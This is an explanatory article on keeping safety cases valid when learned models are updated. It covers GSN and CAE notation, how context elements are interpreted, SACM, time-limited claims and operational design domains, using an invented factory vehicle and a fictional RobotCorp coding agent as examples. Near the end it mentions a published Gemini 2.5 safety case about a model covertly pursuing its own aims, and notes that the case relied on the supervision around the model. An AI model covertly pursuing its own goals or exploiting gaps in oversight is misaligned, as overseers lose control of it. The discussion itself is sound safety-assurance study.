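# Keeping a safety case tied to its context of use when a learned model is updated

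## What a safety case is and why model updates trouble it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for systems whose failure can kill people or wreck property, such as reactors, aircraft and cars. The argument begins with one broad claim, splits it into narrower claims, and ends each branch in evidence a sceptic can inspect, such as a test report or a calculation. Britain introduced the first formal safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and carmaking, healthcare and high-rise building later adopted them. Since 2024 the companies that build the most capable AI models have taken an interest, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies.

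Retraining a component that learns from data is a problem for a safety case because the component's behaviour changes while the written argument stays the same.

The organisation that builds or buys the system normally writes the case. For British military equipment, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) tells each project to name one person to oversee the documents, to have qualified and experienced people write them and, where necessary, to send them to independent reviewers and outside regulators. In this procedure, the safety case is the whole body of argument and evidence, and the safety case report is a summary that the project issues at milestones such as the start of user trials. Designers and assessors read the case to find weaknesses in it, and certification authorities read it to decide whether to approve the system. *A Structured Approach to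 Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds auditors, who need the case to hold a developer accountable from one version of an AI system to the next.

Driverless cars are coming under the same regime. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted international rules for them. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as built around a safety-case approach, in which a manufacturer must show that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk and keep monitoring and reporting once the cars are in service. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the binding regulation on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

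The Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case ends with the words "for a given application in a given environment". Every serious definition has a similar phrase, because the evidence comes from tests run in particular lighting, at particular speeds and on a particular version of the product. The results apply to other conditions only as far as someone can argue that they carry over.

A safety case may cover only narrow conditions. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the complete safety case for the learned component of an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians. The team built the brake and ran it in a driving simulator. They restricted it to single-lane country roads in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at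 constant speed. These conditions are the brake's operational design domain. Even this limited domain required 34 separate items of documentation and evidence, none of which covers the same car at dusk.

### Drawing the argument

Long arguments in prose are hard to check, so safety engineers often draw them as diagrams. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional body, now maintains its rules. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six core elements.

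A *goal*, drawn as a rectangle, contains a claim, a statement that is either true or false. A *solution*, drawn as a circle, points to an item of evidence. If the step from a goal to the goals beneath it needs explaining, the author can put a *strategy* between them. A strategy is drawn as a parallelogram and contains a short description of the reasoning, such as "argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards".

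The other elements help the reader interpret a claim. A *context* element limits or explains the claim it is attached to, either by referring to a document, such as a list of hazards, or by stating a fact. An *assumption*, drawn as an oval marked A, is a statement that the argument relies on but does not support. SCSC's example is "All credible hazards have been identified". A *justification*, drawn as an oval marked J, gives the author's reason for a choice, for instance that an industry standard permits the method.

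Two kinds of arrow join these shapes. SupportedBy, with a solid head, runs from a goal to whatever supports it. InContextOf, with a hollow head, runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. A context attached to a goal also applies to everything that supports that goal. The arrows must not form a loop, so no goal can support itself, directly or indirectly.

An author who uses SupportedBy arrows to connect two sub-goals to a goal is asserting that the sub-goals, if both true, are *sufficient* to establish the goal. SCSC states that GSN documents an argument somebody asserts, and that using it does not establish that the argument is true. Feakins and colleagues use an older phrase, "paper safety", for cases that exist only to rubber-stamp a decision, and a tidy diagram can serve that purpose.

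The other widely used notation is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which the consultancy Adelard developed. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes three elements: a claim that a reader can judge true or false, an optional argument that explains how the claim is supported, and a reference to evidence. CAE has no separate context element, so authors write the scope into the claim, as in Adelard's sample "System X is adequately safe during the shut down phase of operation".

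### Learned models and how they change

A learned model is a component whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules. To train a model that finds people in camera images, engineers run a program that feeds it thousands of labelled pictures, measures its errors, and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the errors shrink. The trained model may work very well, but it contains no readable description of what a person looks like. The brake that Borg and colleagues built combines a trained network, which detects the pedestrian, with ordinary program code, which calculates the time to collision and sends the brake signal. An engineer who edits that code can usually trace what else the edit affects. Retraining, however, can change a great many weights at once, and a safety assessor could learn almost nothing from a list of those changes.

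An *update* is any change to a deployed model, and the word covers several quite different operations:

- **Retraining** repeats the training, usually on fresh or additional data, with the same basic design.
- **Fine-tuning** starts from the finished weights and trains a little further, typically on a smaller and more specialised set of examples.
- **Replacement by a new version** may leave nothing of the old model except its job. Sometimes the owner of the system does not even choose the moment: Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on another company's model, which that company can change without notice.

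A change to the surrounding software can alter what the system does even though the model's weights stay the same. For example, a new camera driver changes the images that reach the model, and a lower detection threshold lets weaker signals trigger the brake. Such changes alter the *configuration*, which is the exact model version together with the software, data, tools, permissions and settings it runs with.

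An update can do damage even when it achieves what its makers wanted. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) warns that even benign updates can have severe side effects such as catastrophic forgetting, a well-documented problem in which a model loses an old ability while learning a new one.

A change in one part of a system can also expose a fault in another part that has not changed. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, reported such a case to the road-safety regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature to stop them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus classified themselves as obstructing it and drove on while its stop arm was still out. Waymo's monitoring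 detected the first known event on 22 September, engineers found the cause in October, and all 3,067 affected vehicles had a fix by 17 November. Nobody was hit, but the cars received 12 citations. The filing does not specify whether the prediction method was a learned model, so this is evidence about updates to complex driving software generally. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) states that a claim about a deployed system "can lapse without an obvious failure". In Waymo's case, a reviewer who rechecked only the parts that had changed would have skipped the feature that sent the cars past the bus.

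Safety engineers did expect their systems to change. Feakins and colleagues insist that a safety case is a through-life document, developed from the first design work until the system is scrapped, and the Ministry of Defence's procedure provides for periodic review. But safety cases used to change less often. Lee and colleagues note that engineers froze aircraft software after certification, and the safety argument then changed little until the next design change or certification cycle. Developers of AI systems keep retraining, fine-tuning, refreshing data and adding tools, and each change can undercut evidence gathered on the earlier system.

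### An invented example

In this invented example, a driverless vehicle carries parts around a factory. A camera films the path ahead, and a learned model (the detector) checks the images for people. When it detects someone in the way, hand-written software signals the brake. The manufacturer's safety argument has eight elements.

| Label | GSN element | Content | Place in the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
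| G1 | Goal | The emergency brake is acceptably safe on shop floor A | Top claim |
| C1 | Context | The detector is version 1.0 | Attached to G1 |
| C2 | Context | The layout and lighting of floor A | Attached to G1 |
| A1 | Assumption | Everyone on foot wears a high-visibility vest | Attached to G1 |
| G2 | Goal | The detector misses a person in fewer than 1 in 1,000 hazardous scenes | Supports G1 |
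| Sn1 | Solution | 3,000 independent test scenes, no misses | Supports G2 |
| G3 | Goal | The vehicle stops within 1.5 metres of a brake signal | Supports G1 |
| Sn2 | Solution | Track tests | Supports G3 |

The reasoning is short enough to need no strategy or justification. If the detector almost always notices a person in danger (G2), and the vehicle stops quickly once it gets the signal (G3), then the brake is acceptably safe on this floor (G1). A real case would need more. For instance, Borg and colleagues treat braking for no reason as a separate hazard, because a driver cannot counteract it.

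A hazardous scene here means one whole encounter in which a person is in the vehicle's path and the brake should act. The 1 in 1,000 figure counts scenes, so it can't be compared directly with a miss rate per image. Borg and colleagues allow their detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, but their camera delivers at least ten images a second, so a pedestrian missed in one image may well be detected in the next.

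The test uses 3,000 scenes because a clear result needs that many. If the detector missed a person in 1 scene out of 1,000, it would have about a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of getting through 3,000 independent scenes without a miss. A worse detector would have a smaller chance. No misses in 3,000 scenes is therefore fairly strong evidence, at the conventional 95% level, that the true miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. The calculation applies only to the tested detector, in scenes like those in the test.

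It is not obvious that high-visibility vests make people easier for learned detectors to see, so A1 may not be the safest item in the table, as it first appears. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, reports a study suggesting that clothing which makes pedestrians stand out to human drivers may make them invisible to automatic braking systems. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports mixed results from night tests by the American motoring organisation AAA. When pedestrians wore high-visibility clothing, some systems avoided more collisions and others no longer detected the pedestrian at all. These findings concern road cars, and factory conditions differ, but whether a vest helps seems to depend on the particular detection system.

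Now the manufacturer collects images from the night shift, retrains the detector on them, and releases version 1.1. The new version may well be better at night, but *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) states that "successful adaptation is not evidence that safety survived the update". The brakes and walls have not changed, and everyone still wears a vest. The diagram has not changed either, so it still shows version 1.0, which the vehicle will no longer run. Before the night shift begins, someone has to decide which parts of the argument still hold.

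## How GSN attaches a claim to its context

The detector's version appears in only one box of the factory vehicle's diagram, the context element C1, so the effect of releasing version 1.1 depends on what a context element means. GSN users have disagreed about that for years, though they agree much more on which parts of an argument a context element applies to.

### How far a context reaches

SCSC starts from the principle that an author can assert a claim only in a specified context. For instance, C2 limits G1 to one floor with one set of lamps, and G1 would be much harder to defend without that limit.

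C1, C2 and A1 are attached to G1 and so apply to everything beneath it. G2 therefore means that version 1.0 of the detector misses a person in fewer than 1 in 1,000 hazardous scenes on floor A, as it is laid out and lit, when everyone on foot wears a vest. The 3,000 test scenes must also fit that description. C1, C2 and A1 apply to G3, the claim about stopping distance, as well, but they are less useful there. Formally, G3 now concerns a vehicle that runs version 1.0, although the detector does not affect how well the tyres grip the floor.

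Nothing in the supporting argument may contradict or undermine the relationship between a goal and its context. The manufacturer therefore can't update the safety case just by adding new test results. Suppose it tests version 1.1 on 3,000 fresh scenes and adds the report under G2 as a second solution. As long as C1 names version 1.0, the new report concerns a detector outside the claim's scope. The manufacturer must also change C1 to name version 1.1, which puts the old report outside that scope.

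An assumption attached to a goal likewise applies to the goals below it. Because A1 is attached to G1, the manufacturer asserts G1 only for a floor where everyone wears a vest. A visitor without a vest does not refute G1, because the manufacturer made no claim about that situation.

An assumption attached to a strategy instead concerns the step from the sub-goals to the goal above them. For example, the manufacturer might add the strategy "argument over detecting a person and then stopping" with the assumption "the brake signal always reaches the brakes". If a loose cable makes the assumption false, the vehicle can still hit someone even if G2 and G3 are both true.

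A justification applies only to the box it is attached to. For example, G2 might have the justification "the site's risk assessment permits a miss rate of 1 in 1,000", which gives a reason for the number without changing what G2 means. An author who needs the same reason elsewhere has to write it again or draw another arrow. An out-of-date justification therefore casts doubt on one box, whereas an out-of-date context can cast doubt on everything beneath it.

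Large arguments are often split into modules, for instance because a supplier writes the part about its own component. GSN has a "contract" module that records how goals in one module support a goal in another. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) gives an example of a contract with a separate claim that the supporting goals hold in a context consistent with the context and assumptions of the goal they support. If the vehicle's manufacturer had bought the detector together with its safety argument, an update would put this claim in doubt. The supplier's module could refer to version 1.1 while the manufacturer's still referred to 1.0, and a reviewer who read only one of the modules would not notice the mismatch.

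### What does not belong in a context box

Authors write a context as a noun phrase if it refers to something and as a full sentence if it states something. In the factory diagram, C2 ("The layout and lighting of floor A") is a noun phrase and C1 ("The detector is version 1.0") is a sentence.

In its guidance, SCSC warns against two misuses. One is putting evidence in a context box. SCSC's example is a claim about a system's failure rate with a fault tree (a diagram of the combinations of faults that could cause a failure) attached as context. The fault tree is evidence for the claim, so it should be a solution. If the factory manufacturer had attached its detector test report to G2 as context, the claim would appear unsupported, and a reviewer auditing the evidence might never open the report.

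The other misuse is to state something as context when it should be an assumption. An example is "System has no common mode failures", which means that no single cause can disable several parts at once.

This second warning casts doubt on C1, because "The detector is version 1.0" is also a statement of fact that the argument relies on and does not support. Perhaps it belongs in an oval marked A. Yet SCSC's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021), which defines GSN's elements for software tools, accepts "The contractors for this project are BTR construction" as a context. The sentences about the detector, the contractors and common-mode failures all have the same grammar. The difference seems to be how much the argument depends on them: a failure-rate claim may no longer hold if parts can fail together, while a change of contractor might do no harm. By that test, the detector's version is much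 closer to the common-mode failures than to the contractors.

An author might try to avoid this trouble by narrowing the context until the claim is easy to defend, but the claim may then not be enough for someone who has to approve the system for real operation. SCSC gives the example of a system that is "safe on Tuesdays". Similarly, if the factory manufacturer left C1 at version 1.0, its argument would stay intact but would cover only a vehicle that is no longer in use.

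The guidance on reviewing arguments asks reviewers to consider whether each piece of evidence is relevant, and gives the example of a claim about a later version of some software that rests on tests of an earlier one. Reviewers reach this question only in the fourth step. In the earlier steps they check that they can follow the argument, that the diagram is well formed and that the author has explained enough. Software can do some of the checking for form. After the night-shift release the factory diagram would still be well formed, because nobody has edited it. Only a reviewer who knows that the detector has changed, and thinks to ask about it, would find the problem.

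### Three readings of one box

The sharpest analysis of what a context element means is by Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument*. It takes an example from the first version of the standard, a goal that reads "Control System is acceptably safe to operate" with the context "Control System Definition", and finds three things the author might mean:

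1. The system in operation matches the definition. This is a claim, and a reviewer has to check it, because a false premise undermines the conclusion.
2. The definition identifies the system that the argument is about. This clarifies the goal and cannot be true or false.
3. The definition is a document where the reader can find details. The effect on the argument is then anyone's guess, because the reader could look up anything in it.

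Tim Kelly, whose 1998 doctoral thesis at York was one of the first specifications of GSN, suggested another possibility to Graydon in conversation, that the lower goals inherit the understanding the context creates rather than the information in it.

Graydon concludes that the standard rules out the first reading, because it forbids using context to support the validity of a claim, but does not rule out the other two. Published examples do not settle which of these is right, since some fit the second reading and some fit the third. One example seems to fit neither. In it, the context attached to a fault tree refers to the earlier analysis that supplied the tree's failure modes, so it gives the source of the evidence rather than the meaning of a word.

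A later style of argument returns to the first reading. In 2011 Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon himself proposed "assured safety arguments", which separate the safety argument from a *confidence argument* that gives reasons for trusting it. The confidence argument has to show, among other things, that every context is appropriate for its role and free from flaws. One of its top-level goals is that "all asserted context is true".

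The worked example is an insulin pump. Its safety argument has one goal for each of five credible hazards: too little blood sugar, too much blood sugar, electric shock, infection and allergic reaction. The list of hazards is a context element. If the list omits a hazard, the argument fails, yet no goal in the safety argument states that the list is complete. Graydon infers that the context element must contain that claim, which the standard forbids.

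The pump example also includes a claim about versions. One claim in the confidence argument for the pump's design document is that any remaining doubt about whether the authors used the correct version is acceptable. Another is that the remaining doubt about patients altering the pump after they receive it is acceptable. The published extract includes a detailed argument that the word processor used for the document was reliable, but no support for the claim about the correct version.

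Graydon then imagines two people who share the review of a large argument. Reviewer A reads the box that cites the hazard list as an explanation of the term "hazard list", so A sees nothing to check. Reviewer B, who examines a lower part of the argument, reads the same box as a claim that the list is the right one and fit for its purpose, and assumes that someone has already confirmed this. Neither reviewer checks the list, so the system may go into service with a serious hazard that nobody has dealt with.

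Two other readers could interpret the operating context box differently. One thinks it only limits the situations to which the argument applies, while the other finds a description of those situations in the cited document and assumes that reviewers have confirmed it.

These are thought experiments, and Graydon does not report a real accident or a trial with reviewers. But even careful reviewers could make this mistake, and it could easily happen in the factory. One reviewer might take C1 as a note of which detector the argument concerns, while another, reading the test report, takes it as confirmation that the vehicles run that detector, and neither checks the vehicles on the shop floor.

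### Graydon's definition

Graydon proposes that a context element should do only one thing, which is to explain a phrase that the argument uses. The proposal has these rules:

- Every context takes the form "X : Y", where X is the phrase and Y explains it, with a reference to a document where appropriate.
- The explanation applies to the element on which the author places it, to every goal, strategy and solution in the same module that directly or indirectly supports that element, and to the justifications and similar notes on any of these.
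- Readers should judge the argument as if Y stood wherever X appears.
- An author may not give two explanations of the same phrase that apply to the same element.
- An author may not explain a phrase in terms of itself, directly or in a circle.

The accompanying style recommendations are to make explained phrases look different from other text, for example with italics or a link, and to avoid giving a private meaning to words whose ordinary meaning would mislead the reader.

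Graydon redraws the insulin pump argument so that "insulin pump" means the device described in a specific numbered version of a design document, as the maker ships it to wholesalers. "Identified credible hazards" now means the hazards in the hazard log. Because a log can be incomplete, Graydon adds the goal "Hazard log contains all credible hazards". This claim was previously implicit in the context box, and reviewers can now see that it needs evidence. Graydon considered making it a justification instead, or a goal borrowed from another module and attached as context, but either would affect a whole area of the argument and make changes and reviews harder.

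Under the proposal, authors may have to reword their boxes or cite the same document several times, and they no longer have a place for general background. They also can't use context simply to record the circumstances in which they wrote the argument. A date, or the period for which a claim is meant to hold, would have to become part of the meaning of some phrase. Graydon considers the added clarity worth the extra words, but admits that there are very few published examples to test the definition against.

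Version 3 of the standard came out seven years later and did not adopt Graydon's definition. SCSC still states that "a contextual statement makes an assertion in the argument structure". This is hard to reconcile with Graydon's definition of context as an explanation of a phrase, because such an explanation asserts nothing about the world. The quoted sentence is in Part 1, which is binding, while the warning against using context as support is in Part 2, which is only guidance. An author who finds the two in conflict would have good reason to follow Part 1 and treat a context sentence as something that can be false.

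Version 3 also adopted some features of assured safety arguments. According to SCSC's list of changes, authors can now mark a context box, or the arrow leading to it, with a small black square that refers to a separate argument for confidence in that box or arrow. The example is again the insulin pump, with two squares for each of its four contexts. Those squares would have no purpose under Graydon's definition, because nobody can argue that an explanation is true.

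### When the vehicle no longer runs version 1.0

The manufacturer releases version 1.1 but does not update the diagram. If C1 is a claim about the vehicle, it is now false, so G1 rests on a false premise and the manufacturer has no valid argument until it repairs the case. This is the most useful outcome for safety, because an inspector can find the mismatch by comparing C1 with the software on the vehicle. However, someone has to treat C1 as something to check, and under the other two readings nobody has a reason to do so.

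If C1 identifies the system, the argument is as good as it was before the update. It still shows that a brake with version 1.0 of the detector is acceptably safe on floor A. But the brake now in use has a different version of the detector, and it has no safety case. I think this danger is easy to underrate because every statement in the document is still true.

If C1 only points to a document, the release leaves the diagram citing an old specification, but it doesn't make anything false or change what the claim is about. A reader who opens the specification will learn how version 1.0 worked and will have to decide without help whether the difference matters.

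Graydon's form commits the manufacturer to the second reading, but it also makes explicit a choice that the original wording leaves implicit. The manufacturer can write "the detector : version 1.0 of the person-detection model". G2 is then permanently about version 1.0, and the test report continues to support it. The argument still lacks a link to the real vehicle, so the manufacturer should add a goal like the one about the hazard log, stating that "every vehicle on floor A runs the detector that this argument describes", which becomes false on the day of the release.

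Alternatively, the manufacturer can write "the detector : whichever model the vehicle is running". After the release, G1 and G2 are then claims about version 1.1, but the test report still describes 3,000 scenes with version 1.0. The claims still look true, and SCSC leaves the reviewer to judge whether the report is relevant to them. Neither wording keeps the argument sound after an update, but the fixed wording, with its extra goal, at least produces a statement that someone can check against a list of installed software.

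### How SACM stores a context

Much of the checking could be left to software if tools agreed on what a context element is. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is meant to help with that. It is a common data format for safety cases and similar arguments, and its publisher is the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry body that sets standards for modelling languages. Wei, Kelly and colleagues, in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, describe it as richer in features than the existing notations and map those notations onto it. SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* gives the translation for GSN:

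| GSN element | SACM element | In the factory argument |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Claim | G1, G2, G3 |
| Assumption | Claim marked "assumed" | A1 |
| Justification | Claim marked "axiomatic" | None |
| Context that states something | Claim marked "axiomatic" | C1 |
| Context that refers to something | Reference to an artefact | C2 |
| Solution | Reference to an artefact | Sn1, Sn2 |
| InContextOf arrow | Asserted context | The arrows from G1 to C1, C2 and A1 |

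"Axiomatic" means that the author offers the claim as true without further argument. So SCSC's translation divides Graydon's readings between the two kinds of context by grammar, turning a sentence into a claim and a noun phrase into a pointer. As the diagram stands, a tool would store "The detector is version 1.0" as a claim that needs no support, and the release would make that claim false. If the author had written "Specification of detector version 1.0", the tool would store a link to a file, which can't be true or false.

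SCSC's translation is also inconsistent. Its text makes a context sentence axiomatic, but the program code in its annex does not set that mark, although it sets the corresponding marks for assumptions and justifications. In the code, a context sentence therefore keeps SACM's default mark, "asserted", which is the mark an ordinary goal receives. A toolmaker who followed the text would export C1 differently from one who followed the code.

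The draft of the next version, OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, v2.4*, adopts Graydon's position. It defines context as "PHRASE is interpreted as EXPLICATION" and copies the rules on scope, uniqueness, circularity and misleading words almost unchanged. A context is therefore no longer a claim, even when it contains a sentence. The draft makes one concession that Graydon did not, allowing an author to leave the explanation empty and cite another element. The reader then interprets the phrase "in the context of" whatever the author cited. This allows vague references again, although the author must at least name the phrase to which the reference applies.

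OMG does not appear to have adopted the proposal yet. Robert Martin of MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, filed the request for it in April 2026. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel 2.4 RTF Agenda* (2026) shows that the task force for version 2.4 planned to go through all its issues and five ballots on 4 June. OMG's public issue list, *SACM 2.4 RTF*, still showed the request as open after an update on 15 June. The September agenda of the board that reviews OMG's specifications, *Architecture Board Agenda* (2026), had no item on SACM. The published version 2.3, from October 2023, allows either a claim or a reference to serve as context, so it does not settle which reading is correct.

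Even adoption would have a limited effect, because the new definition appears in a chapter that OMG labels informative. A toolmaker could presumably ignore it and still follow the binding parts of version 2.4. Another of Martin's requests may matter as much for learned models. In it, Martin complains that SACM does not define the subject of a claim, so the subject "could be ambiguous". For example, once a detector has two versions, a claim that "the detector" rarely misses people could be about either one.

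### Scope without a context box

Graydon's proposal does not apply to CAE, where the scope is part of the claim. The top claim for the factory might read "The emergency brake, with detector version 1.0, is acceptably safe on floor A as surveyed, provided that everyone on foot wears a high-visibility vest". This wording is clumsy, but it leaves less room for dispute because the version is part of the sentence's subject and a reader does not have to decide whether a separate context box counts as a premise.

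CAE, however, has no inheritance rule to carry the scope down to lower claims. If the author shortens the next claim to "The detector misses a person in fewer than 1 in 1,000 hazardous scenes", it no longer mentions the version, the floor or the vests. The author has to repeat each condition wherever it matters, and forgetting one makes the claim broader than its evidence. On the other hand, the stopping-distance claim can accurately leave out the detector, which GSN does not allow while C1 is attached to the top goal.

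Assurance 2.0 is a stricter way of using CAE that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in a 2021 manifesto. Their main addition for this purpose is the *side-claim*. Each step of the argument has one, which states the conditions under which the lower claims are enough to establish the claim above. The author has to support a side-claim like any other claim. For the factory's top step, it could be "on floor A, a vehicle that detects a person and stops within 1.5 metres of the brake signal does not hit anyone". Written out like this, the claim is clearly open to question, because someone might step out from behind a rack less than a metre ahead. The original diagram has no box for recording that possibility.

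Side-claims can also tie an argument to a version of the detector. CAE has a standard step called substitution, in which the writer shows that something holds for one object and concludes that it holds for another. Here the lower claim would be that the tested detector has a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, the upper claim would be that the detector on the vehicle does too, and the side-claim would be that the two are equivalent in every respect that affects how often they miss people. While the vehicle runs version 1.0, the manufacturer can support the side-claim by checking that the installed file matches the tested one. Once the vehicle runs version 1.1, the files differ, and the manufacturer needs another reason to believe that the new detector is at least as good at noticing people as the old one.

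## Stating the time, the setting and the audience of a claim

Once the manufacturer has named the detector's version, a reader knows which system the claim is about, but still needs to know how long the claim holds, in what conditions, and whose judgement it has to satisfy. In the factory diagram, C2 and A1 cover the conditions, but nothing covers time or audience. GSN has no core element meant for either.

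### How long the claim holds

An assurance case is the same kind of argument as a safety case, but it can be about any important property of a system. The 2013 vocabulary of the international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that a property of the system stays within certain limits, with limited uncertainty, for a "duration of applicability" and under stated conditions. By that definition G1 is incomplete, because it has conditions but no duration.

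The missing duration matters because risk builds up with use. Suppose floor A sees two hazardous scenes a day and the detector misses a person in just under 1 scene in 1,000, so G2 is true. The chance of at least one miss is about 1.4% over a week and about 52% over a year. A site manager might accept the brake for a one-week trial and refuse it for a year, but the diagram would be the same for both.

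According to CSA Group, which publishes the standard in Canada, the scope excludes assurance for services that are operated and managed on an ongoing basis. A detector built into a vehicle is plainly a product, but a model that a supplier hosts and keeps changing while customers use it looks more like a service, so the standard may not cover it.

A GSN author can write the period into the top goal, or put it in a context element attached to that goal so that the lower goals inherit it. Either way, the period is ordinary text, which a tool can't easily compare with today's date. OMG has added types for dates and durations to the draft of SACM 2.4. These types extend the format's most general element, so a tool could presumably attach a period to any claim. But like the draft's new definition of context, they are not binding on toolmakers.

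A claim about a frozen detector still needs an end date, because the conditions around the detector change in ways the author cannot fully list in advance. Workers may get used to the vehicle and start stepping in front of it, or someone may move a rack. An end date makes somebody recheck the claim even if no listed condition has changed.

### A claim with a three-month window

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through a time-limited safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share a workspace with people, for example in car factories. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 model, to write software for the robots. The top claim of the safety case is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is less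 than 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

The claim covers the agent as first installed and any updates during the three months, which are the *claim window*. Barrett and colleagues define the agent's configuration by its model version, its scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools and tasks) and its permissions. If any of these changes, for instance because RobotCorp moves from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 2.6, the company has to validate the agent again. Until the new configuration passes, the agent can propose code but can't merge it into the product.

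On the first day of the window, RobotCorp is making a claim about versions that may not exist yet. It has no test results for them and can only promise that no version will have full permissions before passing the tests. For later versions, the claim therefore depends on the quality of those tests and the enforcement of that rule. The supporting claim about how well RobotCorp checks the agent's code applies to only one specified configuration, and RobotCorp has to gather the evidence again after each change. Barrett and colleagues describe the window as a period through which the company keeps the claim current, and they compare this duty with those in ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products.

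The factory could adopt the same rule and run a vehicle that receives version 1.1 at walking pace, with an attendant, until the new detector passes its tests. For this to work, someone has to notice the change, which is easy when the manufacturer installs the file itself but harder with a hosted model. Lee and colleagues warned that a supplier can alter such a model without notice. If the version name stays the same, nothing in RobotCorp's record of the configuration will trigger a new validation.

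RobotCorp's claim also involves a second, much longer period, because the company counts harm over the whole lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. A fault that the agent writes in the second month might injure someone eight years later, and that injury would still count against the three-month claim. Switching the agent off after three months stops new code but does not remove faults from robots already in use. If the claim said only "safe for three months", readers would have to guess whether later injuries count.

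Risk accumulates over successive renewals. If each window uses up its allowance of 1 in 10,000, the risk is about 1 in 2,500 over a year and about 1 in 250 over ten years. Someone therefore has to decide whether the target applies to each window or to the whole life of the system. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive the 1 in 10,000 figure or assess how confident anyone should be in it, so it is better read as an example of how to state a claim than as a recommended target.

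### Where the claim holds

For driverless vehicles, engineers record the setting as an operational design domain. The engineering body SAE defines this term in its standard J3016 as the operating conditions a driving system is specifically designed for, including geography, weather, time of day and road features. Borg and colleagues, for example, gave their pedestrian braking system a very small domain. In GSN, the operational design domain normally goes in a context element.

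The factory's context element, "the layout and lighting of floor A", is much vaguer. If the lamps stay just as bright all night, it may already cover the night shift. If the factory dims half of them at ten o'clock, coverage depends on whether "lighting" meant the daytime level or the level at any hour. With the lamps dimmed, the manufacturer is about to change both the detector and the setting. If it tests version 1.1 only by day, it will have evidence about the new detector but none about the new setting. Stating a minimum light level in lux would remove most of the doubt.

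AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building a safety case around a machine-learning component, requires a description of the component's setting before anyone trains it. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, divide the method into six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. In the scoping stage, engineers start from the system's safety requirements, which come from a hazard analysis. They also need descriptions of the whole system, its operating environment and the component's role in the system. In the requirements stage, they turn the system's safety requirements into ones that a model can meet or fail.

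The setting determines which errors are dangerous. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises road signs. If it misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it reads a sign correctly but gets its position wrong, a car on a motorway may obey a sign meant only for exiting traffic and stop in the main carriageway. The same small position error would probably do no harm on an empty lane with one sign. An engineer who knew only the model's accuracy could not tell these situations apart, which is why Paterson and colleagues separate claims about safety from claims about performance.

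AMLAS also makes omissions visible. It supplies argument patterns in GSN, with gaps in curly brackets for the details of the particular system, so a missing description of the operating environment appears in the diagram as an unfilled gap. This helps someone writing a new safety case more than someone revising one after an update, because by then every gap contains text and nothing shows that the text is old. Paterson and colleagues designed the method mainly for conventional models trained on labelled examples before deployment, rather than for generative AI, so it would fit the factory detector better than RobotCorp's coding agent.

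Barrett and colleagues describe the agent using what they call the system-in-context. This description states what is inside the boundary of the case, what belongs to the environment and what is out of scope. It should also record how the system can change while the claim lasts. RobotCorp assures its own configured agent and places the Gemini model, as Google supplies it, in the environment, so the part most likely to change is one that RobotCorp relies on but does not assure.

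The setting also narrowed as the work went on. Barrett and colleagues first considered letting the whole company use the model, but they could not support a claim that broad, so they limited the agent to the product development team. This resembles the system that is "safe on Tuesdays", and their method asks reviewers whether a case holds together only because its author has narrowed the boundary. Here the narrower deployment would still be useful. But part of the limit was a policy with no technical enforcement, so people outside the permitted group might use the agent undetected. Barrett and colleagues also list an open objection that no boundary would answer, which is that continued use of the agent may change employees' behavior in ways nobody can foresee.

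### Borrowing the supplier's safety case

A company that buys a component would like to reuse the supplier's safety case. Google DeepMind had published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 about harm the model might cause by covertly pursuing its own aims. Barrett and colleagues tried to use it for RobotCorp but could not, mainly because of its scope.

Google DeepMind had argued only about deployments inside Google, so it could assume that Google's staff and systems would supervise the model well. RobotCorp has different staff and systems. As Barrett and colleagues put it, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". They add that Google DeepMind presented its argument as showing that the model was unable to cause severe harm, when the argument depended on the supervision around the model. This might make little difference inside Google, but a customer who accepted this description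 could install the model without the supervision and believe that the argument still applied.

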